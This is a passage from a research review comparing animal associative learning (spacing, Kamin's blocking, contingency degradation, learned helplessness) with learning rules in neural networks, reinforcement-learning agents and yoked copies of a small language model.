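A limited search found no experiment that varied the inter-trial interval (ITI) in a deep agent and measured how much it learned per trial. It is less certain that no one has done this with a model that learns from its prompt. Three schedules would be enough for the experiment, and the learning rules predict different results for them. The table gives the number of trials needed relative to the schedule in the top row.

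| Cue to reward | Between rewards | Delta rule | One-step temporal-difference learning | Learning set by time between rewards | Learning set by C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 | About 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 | More than 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The predictions in the last two columns assume that learning per trial is proportional to the time between rewards or to the ratio, as the mouse data suggest. The experimenter should use the same number of weight updates per trial on every schedule, so that the effect of extra training isn't mistaken for a spacing effect.

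If an agent learns more per trial when trials are spaced further apart, resetting its recurrent state just before each cue would show whether the effect depends on a memory of the wait. The gap should also contain nothing the agent could use as a clock, such as a score that falls at every step or space to move around in. In a prompt, the experimenter could give the gap as a fixed-length timestamp, so that a ten-minute wait takes up no more text than a one-minute wait.

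## Blocking: when a trained cue prevents learning about a new one

Blocking experiments use two cues, unlike the experiments so far, which used one and varied when or how often reward followed it. An animal first learns that one cue predicts an outcome. The experimenter then adds a second cue, and the outcome follows the pair as reliably as it followed the first cue alone. The animal learns little or nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome always followed it. Theodor (1965) traces the term to a 1964 report by the psychologist Leon Kamin.

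### Kamin's rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, used shock instead of food as the outcome. Hungry rats pressed a bar for pellets. Four times a session, a three-minute cue came on and ended in a brief shock, whatever the rat was doing. Rats that had learned that the cue predicted shock stopped pressing while it was on. Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing completely.

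Kamin used a noise and a light as cues, and at the end presented the light alone. The table gives the median ratio on the first test trial for each group of 8 to 20 rats.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 16 trials of noise | 8 trials of noise and light | 0.45 |
| Compound only | None | 8 trials of noise and light | 0.05 |
| Noise only | 24 trials of noise | None | 0.44 |
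| Reversed order | 8 trials of noise and light | 16 trials of noise | 0.25 |

The compound-only rats almost stopped pressing when they saw the light. The blocking group had seen the same eight pairings of light and shock, but it responded like the noise-only group, which had never seen the light before. The earlier training with the noise had prevented any measurable learning about the light. (Both ratios are slightly below 0.5 because a new light disrupts pressing a little.)

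Kamin's data showed that the rats noticed the light, although he had first suspected that they didn't. In 153 rats trained with the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when Kamin first added the light, so the rats had detected a change. They could also learn about the light if it signalled something new. When Kamin left out the shock on trials with both cues, the ratio was 0.31 by the second such trial, compared with 0.02 for rats that got the noise alone without shock.

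He also found that blocking was only partial if he stopped the noise training early, but remained complete even with many more compound trials. Extinguishing the noise removed the block if he did it before adding the light, but not if he did it after the compound trials.

### One error for all the cues

The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces blocking because all the cues on a trial share one prediction error. In their paper on *PALMS*, a simulator for such models, Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) call this a global error and contrast it with earlier rules that gave each cue its own error.

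With a learning rate of 0.2, the noise reaches 0.97 after 16 trials. The light starts at 0, so the joint prediction on the first compound trial is also 0.97. The two cues split the remaining error of 0.03, and the light ends at about 0.01. In the compound-only group, the error starts at 1 and each cue reaches 0.49 after eight trials. Error correction produces blocking only if the cues share the error. If each cue had its own error, the light would reach 0.83 in both groups.

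The same arithmetic fits another of Kamin's results. If the shock stops when the light joins a fully trained noise, the noise's value falls to 0.5 and the light's to −0.5, making their joint prediction 0. The noise alone should then still predict some shock. After eight unshocked compound trials, Kamin's rats had a ratio of 0.41. When the noise came on alone, the ratio dropped to 0.17, meaning that the rats were afraid of it again.

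Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two kinds of explanation for blocking, in which either the outcome or the cue loses its power to produce learning. The Rescorla–Wagner model is of the first kind, because the outcome produces no learning once the noise predicts it.

### Fifteen failures to find it

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, and researchers have reported it in humans, rabbits, honey bees and snails. But *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 attempts to obtain it in mice and rats, none of which found a significant effect.

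Maes and colleagues first trained their control group on a different cue, B, and then gave it the same compound trials as the blocking group. This gave both groups equal experience with the outcome, which Kamin's compound-only control does not do. The experiments took place in three laboratories and used both shock and food. They estimated that the studies had ample power to detect effects of the published size. A combined analysis gave a Bayes factor of 0.13, so the data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was.

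The last experiment, with 60 rats, followed a published food-reward study as exactly as possible. In the test, both groups hardly responded to the added light, which could have hidden a difference between them. However, removing the experiments with that problem only changed the Bayes factor to 0.16. The rats could learn about the light, because they did so when Maes and colleagues later paired the light alone with food.

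In a 2018 commentary, Soto argued that existing theory already predicts when blocking occurs, based on whether the two cues involve the same sense. Maes and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, that ten of the 15 experiments used cues of the same sense. That leaves five experiments to explain, including the 60-rat replication, which combined a light with sounds.

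Maes and colleagues still consider blocking a real effect, but think it depends heavily on details nobody has identified. An artificial agent that doesn't show blocking may therefore still be behaving as animals do. The agent needs to be compared with a particular animal experiment, with its own cues and amounts of training.

### A memory that blocks and a memory that cannot

Linear attention has an explicit learning rule, unlike most networks that learn from their context. *Attention as Conditioning* uses this rule to derive blocking exactly. The network stores what it has read in a matrix S. Each trial supplies a key vector k that represents the cues and a value vector v that represents the outcome. When a cue q is presented at test, the network returns qS.

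The simplest version adds each pairing to the memory:

S ← S + kᵀv.

This is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens an association whenever two things occur together. A variant called DeltaNet stores only the part of the outcome that the memory failed to predict:

S ← S + α kᵀ(v − kS).

When k contains two cues, kS is their joint prediction, so the second formula is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with its shared error, applied to a vector of outcomes.

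Let a, b and c be cues represented by orthogonal unit vectors, so they have nothing in common. The blocking group gets p₁ trials of a followed by the outcome, then p₂ trials of a + b. The control group gets c instead of a in the first phase. Both groups are then tested on b. The blocking index is 1 minus the blocking group's response to b divided by the control group's response to b. It is 0 if there is no blocking and 1 if blocking is complete.

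Under the Hebbian rule, the first phase adds nothing in the direction of b, and every compound trial adds 1. The response to b is therefore p₂ in both groups, so the index is exactly 0 regardless of the amount of training. The index is also 0 if the memory decays, because the contributions from the compound trials decay equally in both groups.

Under the delta rule, the part of the outcome that a still fails to predict after the first phase is

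ε = (1 − α)^p₁.

On each compound trial, a and b both move by α times the current error, so the joint prediction moves by 2α times the error, and the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2α. Adding up what b gains gives

blocked response = (ε/2)(1 − (1 − 2α)^p₂)

control response = (1/2)(1 − (1 − 2α)^p₂).

The two differ only by the factor ε, so the index is 1 − (1 − α)^p₁. With α = 0.1 and eight trials in each phase, b ends at 0.18 in the blocking group and 0.42 in the control group, and the index is 0.57. With 16 trials in the first phase, the index rises to 0.81. This agrees with Kamin's finding that more training with the noise produced more blocking. The index does not depend on the number of compound trials, which also fits his results with rats.

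With the paper's settings of α = 0.3 and eight trials, the formula and the simulation both gave 0.942. Across five learning rates, the simulations matched the formula to within one part in ten million. This checks the algebra and the code, but it does not yet test trained networks.

The result also depends on how the network represents two cues together. If it rescales the compound to length 1, each cue appears in it at only 71% of its usual strength. The index then becomes

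(1 − (1 − α)^p₁)/√2,

which is 0.67 for the paper's settings and can never exceed 0.71, however long the first phase lasts. The paper measured 0.672. Rescaling its inputs is a common step in a neural network, so a designer could weaken blocking without touching the learning rule.

### What the trained networks did

A trained network learns its keys and values, so training could have undone the memory rule's effect. *Attention as Conditioning* tested this with small networks of one or two layers. The networks were trained only on sets of random cue–outcome pairs, never on anything like a blocking experiment, and were then put through the blocking procedure with their weights frozen.

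The first measure was how closely the direction of the network's output matched that of the outcome. By this measure, the blocking index was 0.084 for one-layer networks with a delta-rule memory and 0.002 for those with a Hebbian memory. The two kinds had learned the association task about equally well. The 0.084 doesn't mean 8% blocking, because weak and strong memories of the same outcome point in the same direction and so score the same.

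The second measure avoids this problem. The researcher trained another cue, G, with a different outcome and then presented b and G together. The response should be close to G's outcome if b is blocked, and a mixture if it isn't. The effect was 0.103 for the delta rule and 0.017 (standard error 0.024) for the Hebbian rule. In two-layer networks, the effects were 0.109 and 0.021.

The difference between the two memory rules therefore remained after training, in the predicted direction and on both measures. Its size is still unclear. These tests gave the cues separate sets of features, and when the cues were dense random vectors, the direction measure showed almost no blocking in any two-layer network. The paper attributes this to the measure. That may be right, but the evidence still depends on a favourable kind of cue.

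The paper also tests a memory rule, based on Pearce and Hall's theory, that gives each cue its own learning rate. It scored 0.123 on the second measure. But this rule keeps the shared error, so the result can't show whether a change in the cue's own learning rate would be enough to produce blocking.

Ordinary softmax attention scored only 0.014 on the second measure. A single layer with the cues described above should show no blocking. Softmax attention averages the stored outcomes, giving more weight to trials that resemble the current cue. When b appears, the first-phase trials resemble it equally little in both groups, and the compound trials resemble it equally well. All of these trials ended in the same outcome, so the average is also the same in both groups. Standard language models stack many such layers and could compute something more elaborate, so this doesn't rule out blocking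 in them, but their attention formula gives no reason to expect it.

### Agents that learn in their weights

Whether a value-learning agent should show blocking depends on how it represents the cues. If the light and the noise are separate inputs to a network with one value estimate, the agent learns about both from the same prediction error, and blocking should occur, at least roughly. If the agent instead keeps a table with one entry for each combination of cues, the compound trials never change the entry for the light alone. The agent will then ignore the light in both groups, so the experiment can't test for blocking.

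A policy-gradient agent can show blocking without predicting reward. Suppose that each cue adds to the log-odds of pressing, and that the reward is 1 for pressing and 0 for holding back. The average update to the weight of every cue present is αp(1 − p), where α is the learning rate and p is the probability of pressing, whatever baseline is subtracted from the reward. If the agent already presses 98% of the time when it hears the noise, p(1 − p) is about 0.02 when the light is added. In a control agent that starts the compound trials at 50%, it is 0.25. The light gains strength about 13 times more slowly at first in the blocking group because the probability of pressing is already near its maximum.

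This kind of blocking should weaken as the number of compound trials increases. With half as many compound trials as noise trials, the blocking index for the light's log-odds is about 0.81. With ten times as many compound trials, it falls to about 0.60. The index would not change under the delta rule, and Kamin found that blocking remained complete. Varying the length of the second phase could therefore show whether an agent's blocking comes from a shared prediction error or from a response near its ceiling. Both index values come from the average update and have not been checked in an agent.

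### How replay changes the prediction

A replay memory hardly matters for the usual order of training, but it reverses a prediction when the compound comes first.

Suppose an agent learns about a noise and a light together until each has a value of 0.5, and then gets trials with the noise alone. Under a plain delta rule, the noise's value rises towards 1. The light's value stays at 0.5 because the light isn't present.

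With replay, the agent also relearns from the stored compound trials. Once the noise's value rises above 0.5, the joint prediction on those trials exceeds 1, and the negative error lowers the values of both cues. New noise trials raise the noise's value again, but no trials raise the light's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one replayed compound trial after each new noise trial, the light's value falls from 0.5 to 0.30 after 16 new trials and to 0.11 after 40. It eventually reaches 0, the only value that fits both kinds of trial. Psychologists call this loss backward blocking.

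This is derived from the update rule, not measured. It assumes the two cues' predictions add up and compound trials stay in the memory. If the memory is so small that noise trials push out the compound trials, the agent should behave like a plain delta-rule learner again.

Replay also changes the effect of extinguishing the noise after ordinary blocking. With a plain delta rule, the light's value stays near 0 because the light is absent during extinction. With replay, if the agent's memory holds equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded noise-alone trials, the noise's value settles at 0.5. The stored compound trials still ended in reward, so the light's value rises to 0.5 to make up the difference, and blocking is partly reversed.

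| | Noise first, then both cues | Both cues first, then noise | Noise extinguished after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian memory | No blocking | Light unchanged | No block to lose |
| Delta rule | Blocking | Light unchanged | Block remains |
| Delta rule with replay of all trials | Blocking | Light falls | Block weakens |
| Kamin's rats | Blocking | Weaker response to light | Block remained |

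Kamin's reversed-order group had a ratio of 0.25, which shows less fear of the light than the compound-only group's 0.05. This seems to fit the replay row, but Kamin reports that further control groups showed the difference came from the four-day delay between the reversed-order group's last compound trial and the test. The last column also fits the plain delta rule better. If his rats replayed old trials, this did not affect their fear of the light in the way that this simple model predicts.

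An artificial agent allows a cleaner test because the experimenter can copy it after the compound trials, give noise trials to one copy and trials with an unrelated cue to the other, and compare their responses to the light. Repeating the test with the compound trials deleted from the replay memory should remove any difference that replay causes.

### Blocking that the designers put in

The 2024 model from *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases*, discussed earlier for its fast extinction, also shows blocking. In this experiment, each of the two cues has its own recurrent network, which produces an expectation of the outcome between 0 and about 1. The model adds the two expectations. Surprise is 1 minus this sum, and it sets the learning rate in both networks.

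After 100 trials with the first cue alone, the expectation it produced was very close to 1. When the second cue was added, surprise was therefore almost 0, and the second network learned almost nothing, even though its own neurons were still far from predicting the outcome. Blocking here depends entirely on the shared surprise signal, because without it those neurons would have had a large error to learn from.

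The model also behaves as Rescorla–Wagner predicts when two cues that each fully predict the outcome first appear together. The summed expectation is well above 1, so surprise is negative, and both cues lose strength until their strengths sum to about 1.

These results show that the designers' rule works in a network of fairly realistic neurons. They are weak evidence that artificial networks tend to block, because the designers built in the sum and the surprise signal, which together produce blocking almost by definition. The trained linear-attention networks are somewhat better evidence, because training could have destroyed blocking and didn't, although their designers also chose the delta rule. Stronger evidence would come from a network, such as a softmax transformer or a meta-trained recurrent agent, that has no error term built into its memory and blocks only because of what it learned.

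### Language models and a borrowed equation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply a Rescorla–Wagner formula to language models in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, but they don't test blocking. They gave models a question with 20 pieces of text, some relevant and some inappropriate, such as fake news or hate speech. One fake news item among 20 accurate ones lowered the response quality of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 23%. Adding more inappropriate items lowered quality further, but by smaller amounts.

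To describe this curve, they let Vᵢ be the probability that the model bases its output on text of type i. Their starting formula is

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ),

where λ is the maximum total strength and γ sets how much the other types count. They then assume that λ is 1 and that the probabilities add up to 1. The other types therefore sum to 1 − Vᵢ, and the formula becomes

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ).

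At γ = 1, the value in the original Rescorla–Wagner rule, the update is 0 and nothing is learned. The paper's printed formula divides by 1 − γ, but the algebra gives a multiplication. If γ is constant, both versions are a constant times 1 − Vᵢ, so the error doesn't affect the shape of the fitted curve. But the formula no longer includes the competition between cues that produces blocking. In the remaining formula, a type of text gains less influence the more it already has, and many other formulas would give a curve that flattens in the same way.

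The experiment could not have revealed blocking, because it had no first phase that trained one cue and no control group without that training. Wang, Liu and colleagues also rotated each piece of text through every position in the prompt to average out the effect of order, but blocking depends on which cue comes first.

A direct test would put Kamin's phases into a prompt. The prompt could contain eight trials in which a made-up cue comes before an outcome, then eight in which that cue and a new one appear together before the same outcome, and then a question about the new cue alone. The control prompt should train a different cue in the first phase, as Maes and colleagues did, rather than omit that phase. Omitting it would halve the number of times the outcome appears, which could affect the answer because language models tend to repeat frequent answers. Some cues should also lead to other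 outcomes. The small networks in *Attention as Conditioning* tended to predict the outcome in their context even for cues they had never seen, and a language model with the same tendency would give that outcome for every cue.

Even a clear blocking effect might come from reasoning about the cues. In *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (2019), Schmidt and De Houwer asked people to respond to the colour of words and shapes, which mostly appeared in particular colours. People learned these regularities without being told to look for them, and showed no sign of blocking. Blocking appeared when people were told to learn the regularities. Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about the blocked cue in both cases, but discount it once they reason that the other cue already explains the outcome.

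A language model could reason in the same way, either in its written answer or before it. Comparing the model's immediate answers with its answers after written reasoning would show how much that reasoning contributes. Varying the order of the phases would also help show which process the model uses. If it updates a running estimate by the delta rule, it should show blocking only when the single cue comes first. If it rereads the whole prompt and works out which cue explains the outcome, it should discount the added cue in either order, as a replaying agent would.

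## Contingency: whether reward depends on the cue or the action

Rewards that come without a cue can weaken learning about a cue, much as a trained cue blocks learning about a new one. If a rat gets food whenever a light comes on, but gets it just as often when the light is off, the light doesn't help predict food, no matter how many times the two have occurred together.

Contingency is the degree to which reward depends on the cue. Its usual measure is the difference between two probabilities:

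ΔP = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue).

Suppose food follows a light on 75% of trials and never comes without it. ΔP is then 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. If the experimenter adds free food on half the trials without the light, food still follows the light 75% of the time, but ΔP drops to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Psychologists call this contingency degradation.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule arrives at the same figure if the room counts as a cue, as it did in the explanation of renewal. On trials without the light, only the room is there, so its prediction settles at 0.5. On trials with the light, the two predictions have to add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the light. (This assumes that the animal learns equally fast from rewards and omissions.)

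### Extra water with and without a cue

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 thirsty mice. In the first phase, 40% of trials began with odour A, and water followed on 75% of those. Another 20% began with odour B, which never led to water. On the remaining 40%, nothing happened. After five sessions, the mice licked in anticipation of water when they smelled A but not B.

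One group then carried on as before. A second group got free water on 75% of the trials that had been blank. Those trials make up two thirds of all trials without odour A, so P(reward | no A) rose to 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5, and ΔP for odour A fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The third group got the same extra water on the same share of trials, but after a new odour, C.

Over five more sessions, the mice with free water licked less and less in response to odour A and more between trials. The mice whose extra water had its own odour licked in response to A about as much as the group with no extra water. Both groups with extra water got twice the usual number of rewards, so this difference is also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the mice with free water were no longer thirsty.

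The researchers also recorded dopamine fibre activity in 13 of the mice. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the group with free water. In the group with odour C, the response was unchanged according to the paper's abstract, but the results section shows a small, statistically reliable fall, based on five mice.

ΔP can't explain the difference between these groups. It depends only on how often water comes without odour A, and that was 50% whether or not odour C signalled the water.

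The Rescorla–Wagner rule does better. With free water, the room alone comes to predict 0.75 on the trials that used to be blank, so odour A's own value eventually reaches 0. It would be 0.25 if odour B's value did not become strongly negative, which stops the trials with B from holding down the room's prediction. If odour C precedes the free water, C gains most of the predictive value and the room gains little. Odour A's value is then about 0.56, assuming equal learning rates for every cue. These are calculated end points, but they fall in the same order as the mouse data.

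### Looking back from the reward

The result also conflicts with adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), the model behind Burke's explanation of the spacing effect. Jeong and co-workers introduced it in 2022. After looking back from each reward, the model works out what is likely to follow each cue, using Bayes' rule:

P(reward | A) = P(A | reward) × P(reward) / P(A).

In the first phase of the mouse experiment, odour A came before every reward, and 30% of all trials ended in water. The formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With the extra water, A came before only half of the rewards, but 60% of trials ended in water, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, again 0.75. Free water therefore halves the backward probability but doesn't change the forward one.

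But water with odour C halves the backward probability just as much, since odour A didn't precede that water either. ANCCR itself works in continuous time and compares the strength of a cue's memory at rewards with that memory's average strength. Both are almost the same in the two groups. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with about 21,000 combinations of settings, and none produced the pattern they had found in the mice.

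### Giving the wait a value

In temporal-difference learning, the error when odour A appears is γV(A) − V(wait), where V(wait) is the value of the moment just before. A model without states for the wait sets V(wait) to 0. Free water then doesn't change the error, because water still follows odour A as it did before. If the model has states for the wait, free water raises V(wait), which makes the error smaller.

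A made-up example shows why odour C matters. Suppose a drop of water is worth 1 on delivery and 0.5 at the onset of an odour that is always followed by it. The wait before the next trial again halves the value of anything that trial may bring, and all later trials are ignored.

| | Value of odour A | Value of the wait | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
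| Extra water after odour C | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Free water | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.150 |

Free water can arrive at any moment during the wait, whereas the water that follows odour C always comes a few seconds after the wait ends. Because of discounting, this delayed water raises the value of the wait by less than free water does. Qian and colleagues therefore predict that if water followed odour C more quickly, the response to odour A should fall further.

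The explanation depends on the mouse not knowing exactly when the next trial will start. A simulated learner with perfect timing predicted equal falls in both groups, because the extra water came at the same time in each. A learner with one state for the whole wait reproduced the order of the effects, but to match their size it had to discount future reward more steeply than earlier studies had found. The best version had two states, an early one in which no trial is about to start and a late one in which a trial may start at any time. As the wait goes on, this learner assigns a higher probability to being in the late state, so the value of the wait rises.

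The mice's licking supports this version. Odour B means that no water will come for at least ten seconds, and after smelling it the mice with free water stopped licking, then gradually started again. With a single state for the wait, value would not rise before the next reward. Weaker evidence comes from the dopamine response to odour A, which tended to be smaller on trials when these mice were already licking a lot. The paper calls this effect significant, but its p-value for the eight mice is 0.057.

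The model explains the dopamine response better than it explains licking. The value of odour A is the same in every row of the table, so licking in proportion to value can't explain why the mice licked less for it. Qian and colleagues suggest that the error may also drive some of the licking. But they treat licking between trials as a measure of value, and they don't test how value and error would combine to affect licking.

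They had designed the early and late states by hand, so they also trained recurrent networks of up to 50 units that received only the odours and the water. Each network used temporal-difference errors to learn to predict value, first on the original schedule and then on one of the two schedules with extra water. The error at odour A fell in the networks much as the dopamine response had in the mice. In both cases, the cause was an increase in the value between trials.

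The networks also developed something close to the two states. When nothing was happening, their activity settled at a fixed point, which corresponds to the late part of the wait. It took longer to settle after training with free water. In every network that showed the fall at odour A, a linear formula could recover the early state from the units' activity, explaining at least 57% of its variance. These networks only predicted water and never acted to get it, but they show a contingency effect that nobody built into their structure.

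A deep reinforcement learning agent could show the effect for the same reason if its trials follow one another in a continuing episode. If each trial is a separate episode that begins with the light, there is no wait before the light that free rewards in other episodes could make more valuable, so the error at the light should stay the same. This follows from the update rule, so an agent might seem insensitive to contingency only because of where the simulator resets.

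### The reply from ANCCR's developers

In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that Qian and colleagues overlooked generalisation between cues. If odours A and C both lead to water, a mouse may treat them partly as one cue. In the group with odour C, every reward still follows that shared cue, so a mouse that learns by looking back from rewards has little reason to weaken the cue's association with water. Free water follows neither odour, so it weakens both associations.

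ANCCR's developers report that it matches the mouse data once they add this generalisation, and they point out how quickly the mice learned about odour C. The recurrent networks offer some support, because their activity after odour C was nearly identical to their activity after odour A. But the developers added generalisation after seeing the result. Temporal-difference learning needed a change too, because its simplest version also fails and it works only with a suitable description of the wait.

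Jeong and colleagues also report a result that the networks could not reproduce. They taught mice that each of two tones led to sucrose half the time, and then stopped the sucrose after tone A. Some mice heard only tone A in this phase, while others also had trials on which tone B still led to sucrose. The researchers later stopped the sucrose after tone B too, and then restored the original schedule. The mice that had heard only tone A started licking in response to it again within a few trials. Those that had kept getting sucrose after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it.

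ANCCR predicts this because it updates its backward memory only when a reward arrives. The memory that tone A comes before sucrose therefore stays intact if rewards stop altogether, but weakens if sucrose keeps coming after something else. A plain delta rule erases the association in either case, so it predicts slow relearning for both sets of mice, which is wrong for the mice that relearned quickly.

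Another explanation is that the mice with tone B thought the original schedule was still running, so they overwrote what they knew about tone A instead of storing an exception. To test this, the researchers gave another group five days of tone A alone, then several days of sucrose with tone B. These mice relearned tone A slowly, even though they had undergone extinction under the same conditions as the mice that relearned quickly.

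According to the essay in The Transmitter, ANCCR doesn't generate the dopamine response seen in a virtual reality experiment. When the experiment suddenly moved mice closer to a reward or further away, dopamine briefly rose or fell, as it should if it tracks the change in value from one moment to the next. The essay also objects to using "retrospective" to distinguish ANCCR from temporal-difference learning, because temporal-difference learning uses an error at the reward to correct the values of earlier states.

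The dispute is about what brains do. When an artificial agent learns by changing its weights, its code specifies the learning rule, and the open question is what the agent represents between trials.

### When reward depends on an action

The same measure applies to actions, with pressing in place of the cue:

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press).

A policy-gradient agent with these two options follows ΔP directly. If it presses with probability p and has a learning rate of α, the log-odds of pressing change on average by

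α p(1 − p) ΔP

per trial, whatever baseline the designer subtracts. Cutting ΔP from 0.75 to 0.25 makes learning three times slower at any given p. It doesn't make an agent that already presses stop, because the change is still positive. At ΔP = 0 the average change is zero, as in the derivation for extinction, so the agent has no reason to stop there either.

This changes if each press carries a penalty of 0.3. The last factor becomes ΔP − 0.3, which is 0.45 before the free rewards are introduced and −0.05 afterward. The agent should learn to press under the first schedule and slowly stop under the second.

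Psychologists often test animals this way. If free rewards make an animal press less, they call the pressing goal-directed, meaning that the animal acts on what it knows about the consequences. By this derivation, an agent that stores only tendencies to act would also pass the test if pressing carries a penalty. Passing is therefore poor evidence of goal-directed action in an artificial agent.

Free rewards also change how much reward a subject gets in total. The yoked design avoids this by pairing two subjects and giving both the same rewards or punishments, but only one of them can influence what they get.

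In the best-known experiment, which *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* summarises, pairs of dogs in harnesses received electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and length, but pressing its panel did nothing. A day later, each dog was put in a box where it could escape shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that could end the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs didn't learn.

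Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and that this kept them from trying later. In 2016 they revised the theory, arguing that passivity is the normal response to shock an animal can't control, and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome this passivity.

Russell Church objected to yoked designs in 1964 because the two animals in a pair are different individuals. Suppose, for example, that half of all dogs press after 2 seconds of shock and suffer lasting harm from anything over 5 seconds, while the other half press after 10 seconds and can stand 15. No dog with control gets a shock long enough to harm it. But in a quarter of the pairs, a sensitive yoked dog has a slow partner and gets its 10-second shocks. The yoked dogs will do worse on average even if control has no effect, and testing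 more pairs won't remove the difference.

### Two copies of one language model

Marc-André Schulz removed this problem by pairing copies of a language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Both copies in a pair start with the same weights, so neither is more sensitive at the outset. During training, they diverge only because of the experimental treatment and random draws that favour neither copy in advance.

The copies played a text game with two turns. On each turn, a copy answered A or B, and it learned its reward only at the end. Before the main phase, Schulz trained the model to answer B on the first turn and A on the second. In the main phase, one copy of each pair received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after that sequence and 0.1 after any other, so its ΔP was 0.8. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered, so its ΔP was 0. Both copies lost 0.2 for answering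 B on the first turn, which stood in for the effort of pressing a panel.

Each copy played 512 games over 64 weight updates. Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies mostly learned to avoid the penalty, answering A both times in 2,369 games. A policy-gradient learner should do this when only the penalty depends on its answers.

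Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser, so that only the weights carried over, and trained every copy on a new version of the game with different answer tokens. He ran this test separately with each of the four possible sequences as the target. A copy's gain was its average performance during the 32 test updates minus its performance before them, in percentage points of expected reward after costs.

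The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. The advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, when the target was the sequence they had already practised. They also gained more on targets where they began behind. When the target was A both times, for example, their probability of answering correctly started 2.36 points below their twins' and was 9.66 points above it after four updates. By the 16th update both kinds of copy were close to the maximum, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

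The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight newly trained starting models, and 3.90 points with the larger Qwen3-1.7B. In the repetition with eight starting models, the advantage for one target, A followed by B, was only 0.61 points and was unreliable. Every copy had kept practising that sequence in a second game, so all of them already gave it often when the test began.

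### Gain from control or harm from its absence

A difference between twins could mean that control helped one or that lacking it harmed the other. To distinguish these, Schulz added reference copies that learned nothing from reward and made only the updates for the second game, which all the copies shared. Yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50. Copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, so the effect was mostly a benefit of control.

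The dogs showed a different pattern.

| | Subjects with control, compared with untreated ones | Yoked subjects, compared with untreated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs learning to escape shock | About as good | Worse |
| Model copies learning a new game | 3.81 points better | 0.56 points better, not reliably |

In both cases the subject with control did better than its partner. But the yoked copies weren't helpless, and the copies with control gained something that the dogs with control did not. The revised theory fits the models a little better than the original one, because it attributes the difference to what the subject with control learns. But its mechanism is the suppression of a stress response, and the models have no such response. The models also received rewards rather than shocks, so yoked animals that get free food would be a closer match than the dogs.

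Much of the benefit of control may come from practice. Control led one copy to give the same sequence almost every time, while its twin's answers varied. Schulz trained further copies on the exact answers that the copies with control had given, in the same order but without the individual rewards. These further copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, which is 88% of the 3.81-point benefit. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate practice from reward, because the further copies learned by imitation, which is a different kind of update.

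In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. Each update covered eight games, two of which contained the sequence B then A. Two games per update earned a reward. For one copy in each pair, these were the two games containing B then A, and for the other copy they were two games chosen without regard to the answers. The later test had a new format, with three answers in a row and three options for each, and the model learned it from correct examples instead of rewards.

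The copies whose rewards depended on their answers gained 8.67 points more than their counterparts (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. They also began the test 2.92 points higher. The gain excludes this head start, but a probability can rise faster from a higher starting point, so the head start could still explain some of the difference. Only the first experiment included a comparison with unrewarded copies, so we can't tell how much of this larger difference comes from answer-dependent rewards helping and how much from the other rewards doing harm.

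It is also unclear whether the effect comes from the reward's dependence on the answers. Each update pushed the copy with control in the same direction. The updates to its twin pushed it towards whichever sequences happened to earn the rewards, and these pushes largely cancelled out. Schulz leaves open whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. One test would be to reward a sequence that the model had never learned, since in both experiments it already followed the rewarded rule.

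To locate the source of the advantage in the first experiment, Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from its current answers and a matrix of how much each answer would shift after a small change in the weights. With its own matrix, each approximation closely predicted how its copy would learn. When he gave both twins the same matrix but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage nearly disappeared. Swapping the twins' matrices reversed it. Control had therefore changed how strongly a training step moved the answers, which someone who looked only at the answers could miss.

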